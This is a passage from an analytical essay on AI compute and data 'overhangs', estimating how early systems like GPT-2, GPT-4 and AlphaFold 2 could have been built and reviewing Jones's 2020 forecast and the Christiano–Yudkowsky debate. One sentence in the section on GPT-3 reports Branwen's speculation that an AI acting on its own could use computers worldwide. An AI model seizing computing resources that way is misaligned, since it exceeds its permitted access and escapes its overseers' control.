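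### GPT-2 on a supercomputer from 2005

A more direct method is to divide the training compute a system needed by the speed of an older machine. The blogger dynomight did this for GPT-2 and BlueGene/L, a $290 million supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In late 2005 it could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

10²¹ FLOP / (2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days

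OpenAI never published GPT-2's training compute. The figure of 10²¹ is a compromise between four estimates that range from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹, which would give 8 to 103 days.

The calculation assumes that the machine always runs at full speed. At 35 percent of that speed, the share Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates, the 41 days become about 118. Limited memory would have made even that difficult. Training a model of 1.5 billion parameters takes roughly 24 gigabytes of memory, because the program stores the parameters, their corrections and two running averages. Each of BlueGene/L's 65,536 nodes had about half a gigabyte, so programmers would have had to write software to split one copy of the model across about fifty nodes.

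Failed attempts also take time. Cottier estimated that all the experiments for GPT-3 together cost about four times as much as its final run. At the same ratio, GPT-2 would have occupied the world's fastest computer for about 16 months.

There was plenty of text in total in 2005, though one of dynomight's readers doubts it. Franz Och at Google was already training on more than a trillion words that year, and GPT-2 needed only 40 gigabytes. But Reddit had only just opened, so a team in 2005 could not have used OpenAI's easy method of finding good pages through Reddit and would have needed another filter.

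dynomight doesn't think the sum settles the matter. In 2000 nobody knew how to improve language models much, what a good one would cost or whether it would be useful. Cheaper computing let people run more experiments, good results attracted more researchers and money, and these produced more ideas. The moon landing was different, because in 1961 engineers understood the physics well enough to plan a large investment. To show how much the missing knowledge mattered, dynomight imagines a future society that has rebuilt the technology of 2005 and remembers only that 10²¹ FLOP is enough for a useful text model. It would probably build one sooner than we did.

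Gaming cards would have been a cheaper option a few years later. A commenter in *Implementing old methods more vigorously is more or less exactly what got modern deep learning started* argues that people in 2008, given the recipe for a small GPT model, could probably have had it working in under a year. The commenter's example is GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained on about 400 billion tokens, using about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. If a card of that time sustained 300 billion operations per second, training GPT-J would have taken about 1,500 cards running for a year. GPT-2 would have taken about a hundred.

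### GPT-4 on gaming cards from 2012

Epoch AI simulated training runs much larger than AlexNet's on the same type of card, the GTX 580. It looked for the most training possible in three months before delays in moving data between cards wasted too much of their time. The limit was 10²⁶ FLOP on 16 million cards, enough for a model the size of GPT-4. At $300 each, the cards would have cost about $5 billion, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of around $400 million for the cards that trained GPT-4.

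The numbers are consistent. A GTX 580 has a top speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second, so 16 million of them could do about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. In the simulation, they therefore run at about half their top speed on average.

That speed is optimistic, because some of the settings, including the delay when one card sends data to another, are Epoch AI's guesses. Each copy of the model would be spread over more than 16,000 cards, and about a thousand copies would train side by side. The cards for each copy would have enough memory, about 49 terabytes at 3 gigabytes per card. Reliability would be a harder problem, because if each card failed once in ten years on average, about three across all the copies would fail every minute.

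The estimated price is also too low. At the $500 per card assumed earlier for Krizhevsky's, the cards would have cost $8 billion, but that leaves out the rest of the computers, the buildings, the network and the power supply. Each card draws about 244 watts, so the cards alone would have needed nearly 4 gigawatts, about the output of four large nuclear reactors.

A shortage of text would have been another obstacle. Under Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Buck and colleagues got 976 billion English tokens from the Common Crawl data of 2012 and 2013, about a nineteenth of that amount. Other languages, books and repeated passes over the same text would have narrowed the gap, but probably not closed it. The simulation shows that the chips of 2012 could in principle have done the arithmetic, but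 not that anyone could have built GPT-4 then.

### An old network with new methods

Another way to date an advance is to repeat an old experiment with later knowledge. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network that Yann LeCun had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It had only 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

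The original pictures are lost, so Karpathy used similar ones from a later collection. He then added modern methods one after another and counted the mistakes on 2,007 test pictures.

| Version | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| LeCun's network in 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 |
| With a modern way of measuring error | 87 |
| Also with a modern way of adjusting the parameters | 72 |
| Also with slightly shifted copies of the pictures | 43 |
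| Also with dropout and rectified linear units | 32 |
| Old methods, but about seven times as many pictures | 54 |
| Modern methods and the extra pictures | 24 |

Applying thirty years of ideas removed about 60 percent of the mistakes without any new data, but required almost four times as much training, or nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. Karpathy then found few easy gains left and thought that further progress would take a larger network and so a faster computer.

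LeCun's 1989 training run used about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP over three days, or roughly 250,000 operations per second. At that speed, training one AlexNet network would have taken about 50,000 years, so labelled photographs would have been of little use to LeCun without a faster computer.

Karpathy (2022), in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, asked what could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years and could not think of any single thing. He credited the engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and the people behind Google's image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA. Neither Mechanical Turk nor CUDA existed in 2002.

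By 2009, the hardware to train AlexNet would have been affordable. On the price trend for graphics chips, cards of the same value would have trained the network in about 13 days in 2009 and 22 days in 2007, instead of five or six. Even ordinary processors were affordable, though they gave about a fiftieth of the computing per dollar, which raises AlexNet's $8 of hardware to $400 in 2012 and perhaps $900 in 2009. But a run on ordinary processors would have needed many computers working on one network, and few groups had software for that. Krizhevsky also retrained his network for about a year, so he needed a machine he could use repeatedly.

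Hardware would have mattered even less with later methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate by Hernandez and Brown that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, that reduction equals 11 years of hardware improvement. With the methods of 2019, the hardware of 2001 would then have been enough to match AlexNet at the same cost, but the labels for the training images would have been missing.

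### What an earlier Transformer would have been worth

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the Transformer would have brought a similar benefit no matter when it was invented. They trained small Transformers and LSTMs (the recurrent networks that Google used for translation) and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss.

The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200) and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4 (a perplexity of about 80). Extending the trend to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Someone who invented the Transformer in 2005 and tried it on an ordinary research computer would therefore have gained much less from it than Google did.

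That researcher might also have missed its value. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a design can look only slightly better in a small test, so researchers may need a lot of compute to discover it as well as to use it.

These results also weaken the case for GPT-2 in 2005. A team at the time could have used the LSTM, which dates from 1997, but if an LSTM needs 77 times as much compute, training on BlueGene/L would have taken nearly nine years instead of 41 days. The supercomputer would have been fast enough only for a team that already had the Transformer or something like it.

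The largest models in the experiment had 29 million parameters, so the factor of 77 is an extrapolation. The team found little published work on training large LSTMs well, and better training settings might shrink the gap. The later changes to the Transformer that the team tested, such as new ways of marking word order, added only small gains that did not grow with model size. For language models, the timing of the advance seems to have depended mainly on the invention of the Transformer and on enough compute to show what it could do.

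### AlphaFold 2 and the protein archive

Proteins are long chains that fold into complicated shapes. AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that opened in 1971 and held about 170,000 of these shapes by 2020. In a contest held every two years to predict protein shapes, the best group's median score on the hardest proteins rose from about 40 out of 100 in 2016 to just under 60 in 2018, with DeepMind's first AlphaFold, and to 87 in 2020, with AlphaFold 2.

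Biologists had made the archive for their own work, at great expense, so it fits the idea of a data overhang well. OpenFold, a free copy of AlphaFold 2 that researchers can retrain, gives some evidence of how long the archive had been large enough to train such a model. Its developers found that it still performed well when they trained it on varied sets of as few as 1,000 structures. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* puts OpenFold's full training set at 132,000 chains, so 1,000 is less than 1 percent. The archive passed 1,000 structures in the early 1990s.

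OpenFold's full version is nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. On 90 test cases from the 2022 contest, it scored 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, according to *OpenProteinSet*. But its developers trained it on both the archive and the shapes of 270,000 other proteins, which they predicted with AlphaFold 2 to save money.

Small training sets may also teach a model less about unusual proteins, such as those that can switch between two quite different shapes. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes a version of AlphaFold 2 that other researchers retrained without the alternative shapes. The retrained model predicted 57 percent of those shapes correctly, but consistently failed on the proteins that change shape the most.

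The number of known structures therefore probably did not hold back AlphaFold 2 in the years just before 2020. The 1990s would still have been too early, because the program also compares each protein's sequence with related ones from other species, and biologists collected most of those sequences later, as gene sequencing became cheap. Its network also relies heavily on attention, which dates from 2014.

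### What one researcher could afford

All these estimates assume access to machines that AI researchers rarely got to use. Moravec argued in 1998 that AI progress follows the power of the computer on the researcher's own desk. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). AI researchers had started on some of the largest machines of the day, but as funding fell and their numbers grew, they moved to cheaper ones, which cancelled out the improvement in the technology. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

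Supercomputers were far faster, but their owners had more valuable uses for them, such as physical simulations. Chess was the main exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. AlphaGo later benefited from a similar interest in Go, another famous game.

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available. If it depends on the typical computer, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which computing costs halve every year. In the model, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with a supercomputer each would have enough computing power by year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial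 and error by then.

AlexNet fits Moravec's view very well, since a student trained it at home on two gaming cards. The later systems AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 fit it poorly, because no individual could have paid for them and when they appeared depended on companies funding them.

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for his 2019 newsletter, Gwern Branwen argues that with the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive neural network results years earlier on existing supercomputers, and that those results would have justified the cost. But finding the techniques took many failed attempts, and nobody would pay for those on a supercomputer. On small machines, programs with more hand-written knowledge did better, so neural networks looked like a poor investment. Researchers could afford to fail repeatedly only once a single graphics card was enough for a record result.

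gwern concludes that no earlier idea could have brought deep learning forward by decades. Backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference, because nobody had a computer that could do much with it.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, puts more weight on chance. She uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Most of the parts of deep learning existed by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to them. Hooker calls it a fluke that chips made for video games turned out to suit them well.

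Hooker's history gives little support to the idea that a suitable chip could have come much earlier, even if its arrival was a fluke. Engineers built parallel computers and special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but these failed because they cost too much to develop and had no consumer market. A parallel chip needed millions of buyers to be cheap, and the video game market provided them.

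Neither account explains the last few years before AlexNet, when suitable graphics cards and ImageNet's labels were available but nobody entered a deep network in its contest. The earliest plausible date for an advance seems to fall within a few years of when the necessary compute and data became affordable, and researchers' beliefs and skill account for the rest of the delay.

### A range of dates for each case

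The first date for each case in the table is the earliest that a well-funded group could have built the system if it had the finished recipe and could spend up to about $10 million on hardware. Older chips would have made the systems more expensive. GPT-3 would have cost between $6 million and $9 million in 2013, and Google's translation system about $2 million in 2009, based on the price trend for graphics chips. The second date is the earliest that researchers could have built the system using only methods other groups had already published, allowing about a year for the work. Both dates are rough judgements.

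| Advance | Actual date | With the recipe | Without it | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2007 | 2010 | Someone finds a remedy for overfitting before dropout |
| Google's neural translation | 2016 | 2009 | 2015 | Deep translation networks work without another year of small improvements |
| AlphaGo | 2015 | 2010 | 2014 | A company puts a large team on a board game |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2005 on a supercomputer, 2008 on gaming cards | 2018 | Another filter for web pages works as well as Reddit's votes |
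| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2013 | 2018 | Someone spends millions without the evidence of the scaling laws |
| Codex | 2021 | 2013 | 2018 | A much smaller stock of public code is enough |
| DALL-E | 2021 | 2013 | 2018 | The web already has enough usable captions |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | 2010 | 2018 | Biologists have collected enough related sequences |
| o1-preview | 2024 | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | The first GPT-4 solves hard problems often enough to learn from its successes |

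Most of these advances could have come five to ten years sooner if researchers had already known the recipe, but only one to three years sooner if they hadn't. GPT-2 has the widest range because the supercomputer of 2005 was fast enough to train it, 12 years before anyone published the Transformer.

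## The dispute over whether these advances were overhangs

A company with enough money could plausibly have trained a model like GPT-3 two years before OpenAI did. In July 2020, two months after GPT-3 appeared, Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that companies could already build something far larger. He defined an overhang as a period when people can build transformative AI but don't, because nobody has realised it is possible. He thought GPT-3 would set off projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, on timelines "measured in months".

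### Jones's costs

Jones started from an estimate that GPT-3 cost $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so any of them could afford a $1 billion language model. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology he considered much further from market.

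He then estimated the price of a petaflop/s-day, the unit in which OpenAI had reported GPT-3's training compute. An Nvidia V100 cost about $10,000 and did 30 trillion operations per second. Spreading its price over a year gives

$10,000 / (365 days × 0.03 petaflop/s) ≈ $900 per petaflop/s-day

which Jones rounded to $1,000. A $1,000 gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, could do up to 125 trillion of the simpler operations that suit neural networks, which brought the price down to about $25. He doubted that anyone could get that low in practice, since GPT-3 would then have come much sooner. Multiplying his two prices by GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days gives this range:

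| Training run | At $1,000 per petaflop/s-day | At $25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

Even at the higher price, a run 100 times the size of GPT-3's would have cost less than half a percent of what the three companies spent in a year.

Jones also listed obstacles that money might not remove quickly. OpenAI's researchers expected their scaling law to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3. A model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, though he thought developers could find that much. Connecting 500,000 chips was a very different problem from connecting 500, and testing new methods for it might take longer than a few months.

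Chip supply was a more basic difficulty. Jones estimated that GPT-3 needed about 500 V100s for a year, or 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in one quarter. A project 100 times larger would have needed a whole quarter's sales, and several such projects could have used up the supply. The money existed in 2020, but Nvidia would have had to make many of the chips first.

### Testing the forecast

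Jones later wrote that "measured in months" could mean 18 months at most. By January 2022, no company had announced a language model trained with close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 34 months after GPT-3, with roughly 64 times GPT-3's estimated compute.

That is an average increase of 4.3 times a year. Jones's forecast required an increase of 100 times in 18 months, or about 22 times a year. Epoch AI's figure for leading language models since 2020 is 5 times a year, so GPT-4 came at about the usual pace.

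Nine months after his post, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'" and said reality had fallen well short of his fears. He had assumed other people would react to GPT-3 much as he did, but he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still believed in an overhang of several orders of magnitude, since AI projects could have had vastly larger budgets. Persuading the people who controlled those budgets had proved much harder than he expected.

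This defence has some merit. Money and hardware are still available when their owners are slow to use them, and GPT-4 showed that the technical obstacles could be overcome. Its training used an estimated 230,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, more than 20 times the level at which OpenAI's researchers had expected trouble.

But the overhang model is meant to explain why capability rises abruptly. After GPT-3, the method was public and the result was famous, yet compute grew no faster than usual. GPT-4 also needed a very large purchase of new hardware. The forecast's failure is therefore evidence against a hardware overhang in 2020, though it is consistent with the weaker claim that large companies were slow to make an investment that would have paid off.

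Beliefs can also spread slowly, even after a public demonstration. One reader of Jones's post asked why Google, which had invented the Transformer, had not already trained such a model. Gwern Branwen replied that Google's own researchers were too focused on practical products, while DeepMind expected to build general AI one brain-like module at a time. OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind on those terms, so it had more reason to take the risk of scaling up. Another reader's explanation was that GPT-3 probably cost far more to run than Gmail's text prediction and might have added little value. About two years later, Branwen thought that both Google and DeepMind had moved a long way towards scaling.

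### Did GPT-3 use up one overhang among several?

Branwen has also suggested that GPT-3 used up one overhang, the hardware that a small industrial research budget could buy. Going much further would have taken larger budgets, though still modest by the standards of other industries. He compared the sum needed to a tenth of the cost of one failed drug candidate.

Jones's account has trouble explaining why GPT-3 was over 100 times larger than GPT-2, and why most of the models that followed in 2021 were no more than a few times larger than GPT-3. One would expect both if companies could approve a few million dollars for an experiment without much argument, but not a few hundred million.

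Branwen thought other overhangs remained. Chips keep getting cheaper, developers can compress a finished model so that it runs on less hardware, and an AI acting on its own might be able to use computers all over the world. He wrote that many of these overhangs keep growing.

Readers of Jones's post proposed more kinds of overhang. One pointed to an "architecture overhang", meaning features for parallel computing that chip designers had developed before there was a good use for them. The same reader, who admitted to "seeing overhangs everywhere", also described an "inference overhang": running a model takes much less computing than training it, so a developer who has just trained one can immediately run many copies.

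Because there are so many kinds of overhang, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the claim that one caused an advance. After a jump, someone can nearly always find a resource that was plentiful beforehand. If progress then slows, supporters can say that the resource ran out, and if it speeds up again, they can say that another came into use. The claim can be proved wrong only if they say in advance which resource they mean, how much of it there is and who can use it.

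Branwen's account of GPT-3 can be tested. It implies that large laboratories could already spend a few million dollars on one project, as DeepMind had done with AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It also implies that compute growth should have slowed once that money ran out. Growth did pause, but compute grew by a factor of 4.3 a year on average from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so budgets seem to have grown about as quickly as the earlier trend required.

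His other examples are less useful for explaining the past. Cheaper chips create an overhang only if AI developers stop buying chips for a while, but developers kept buying them. No historical case can test what an independent AI might do with the world's computers.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth and abrupt progress

In September 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky in an online chat about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps. MIRI (2021) began publishing the transcripts that November.

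Christiano expects steady progress wherever many people spend heavily to improve something. A slightly worse system usually comes before a very good one, and if it is useful enough, someone will already have built it. He thinks large jumps happen mostly in neglected areas, where a single well-funded team can quickly do what nobody had tried.

Yudkowsky accepts that one can nearly always find some quantity that changed smoothly, but he denies that this makes the results smooth. He argues that a system with 95 percent of the necessary technology may have almost none of the effect, just as the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not simply aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower.

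The disagreement matters for overhangs. If Christiano is right, a heavily funded field should leave few useful resources idle. On Yudkowsky's view, a large stock of them could go unused despite ordinary competition until someone adds the last missing piece.

They spent a good deal of time on AlphaGo. Christiano said that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, where a stone is a step in playing strength roughly equal to one amateur dan rank. The version that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, and extra hardware explained one of those. To him that looked close to the trend. He then considered AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind rated about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 level. At the old rate of about 200 points a year, and with five years having passed, the lead is

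3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years

He subtracted at least two years for the hardware used during play, and noted that ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate differences at the top. But he also thought he had understated part of the gap, and his final best guess was that the advance came about ten years ahead of schedule. This was a considerable concession, since he had begun by arguing that Yudkowsky overestimated the jump. He thought it happened because very little money had gone into Go before DeepMind arrived.

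Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure of playing strength after the fact because they made progress look smooth. Christiano answered that by "stone" he meant a fixed difference in Elo, and that the graph he relied on dated from 2014. Yudkowsky's stronger point was that AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength even though it contained little that was new to AI as a whole.

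How surprising AlphaGo was also depends on when people made their forecasts. In 2014 Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that if programs kept improving by about one dan a year, one might beat the world champion in about a decade, but it took two years. Yudkowsky recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo only a 20 percent chance against Lee Sedol, but a reader found that two forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, had put its chances at about 65 percent just before the match, when forecasters already knew it had beaten Fan Hui.

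Yudkowsky said that many abilities seemed to have appeared at the same time in GPT-3, and asked whether any measure of the progress from GPT-2 captured that. Christiano replied that OpenAI had spent about 100 times as much on GPT-3 as on GPT-2, and that the model was still "really dumb". The scaling laws support Christiano where loss is concerned, but they did not predict which tasks a model could do, so Yudkowsky's question was still fair.

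Yudkowsky also cited the Transformer as a single insight that made a large difference. In a later discussion, Christiano agreed that it was important but did not agree that it showed how AI might improve explosively. He said that would require the old method to stop improving at, for example, 10²⁵ FLOP while researchers were already working with 10³⁰. A better method could then immediately use a hundred thousand times as much compute.

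This is a clear description of a hardware overhang, and it can be applied to 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. That year, DeepMind used on the order of 100 times as much compute for AlphaGo Zero as OpenAI later needed for GPT-2. Language researchers were therefore using less compute than a large company could afford, but the gap was much smaller than the one in Christiano's example.

Another participant argued that without the Transformer, OpenAI would have tried a larger recurrent network, seen it fail and given up, while unused compute kept accumulating. Christiano thought nobody could know this. Researchers were already combining attention with recurrent networks, so they may have been close to reaching the same idea another way. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they can't show how long someone else would have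 taken to invent it.

The two men had trouble finding a bet that would settle the dispute. Each believed his view already fitted what was happening in AI and expected the other to claim any ordinary trend as support.

### What other technologies show

Christiano, who thought most important technologies had developed smoothly, relied partly on a survey by AI Impacts. The survey found ten jumps of more than a century's worth of progress among 37 trends (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

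The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, comes closest to an overhang. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record then reflected 16 years of improvement in speed all at once. The plane was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships, a gain that would have taken 351 years at the earlier rate. If the Wright brothers' first plane had been able to make the crossing in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the earlier trend.

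Most of the other events have different explanations. Nuclear weapons depended on newly discovered physics and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The Paris Gun, which Germany used against Paris in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building. These explanations resemble the rival accounts of GPT-3, in which a larger budget or a new reason to spend matters more than an idle resource.

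The survey gives some support to Christiano's view about where jumps occur. Trends in features of a product, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including smaller and less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for other trends. People presumably put less steady effort into a single feature than into overall performance. AI Impacts warns that it chose trends likely to contain jumps, so its figures give only a rough upper limit on how common jumps are. AlexNet was a few years ahead of its trend, which was not enough to count as a discontinuity.

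AI Impacts later searched for overhangs in other technologies and reported finding none, though the land speed record came closest. It calculates that the record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-powered cars and then by 164. But when it measured the record against a straight line through its whole history, it found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress.

Progress in fibre-optic cable stalled until engineers combined three design changes. It then caught up with its old trend without going far beyond it, and AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress. Overhangs can be hard to test for in such cases, because new methods may release several years of unused potential in a stalled field and only return it to its old trend.

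The search covered bans and other pauses imposed from outside, so it excluded technical stalls like the one in fibre. The AI cases resemble that stall more than they resemble a ban. Nobody had banned neural networks before 2012, but researchers lacked a working method or did not believe in the one they had. The "No" is therefore weak evidence about AlexNet or GPT-3.

The three reasons AI Impacts gives for its negative result also apply to some cases more than others. The first two are that governments seldom lift a ban completely and that investors and skilled workers leave a banned field. Neither affected the cases here. The third is that a pause reduces demand for the input, which then improves more slowly. That could not have happened with graphics cards before 2012, because gamers were buying them, just as airlines and air forces bought jet engines. It would matter more today, when AI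 developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips.

### Whether to keep the term

*Taboo "compute overhang"*, which found several incompatible uses of the term, suggests asking instead whether developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. Branwen keeps the word but distinguishes overhangs by the type of resource and who can use it. New variants of the term continue to appear, such as "coding overhang" in the title of a December 2025 post that links to Jones's.

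Whether Jones was right depends on the definition of an overhang. If it means that companies could have scaled up quickly, he may have been right in 2020, since they had the money and none of the obstacles he listed would clearly have stopped them. If it means that the hardware already existed and AI was not using it, he was mostly wrong, because one project of the size he expected would have taken about a quarter of Nvidia's annual output of data-centre chips. The slow growth after GPT-3 is evidence against a stock of idle hardware, but it can't show what companies were able to do in 2020, because none of them tried.
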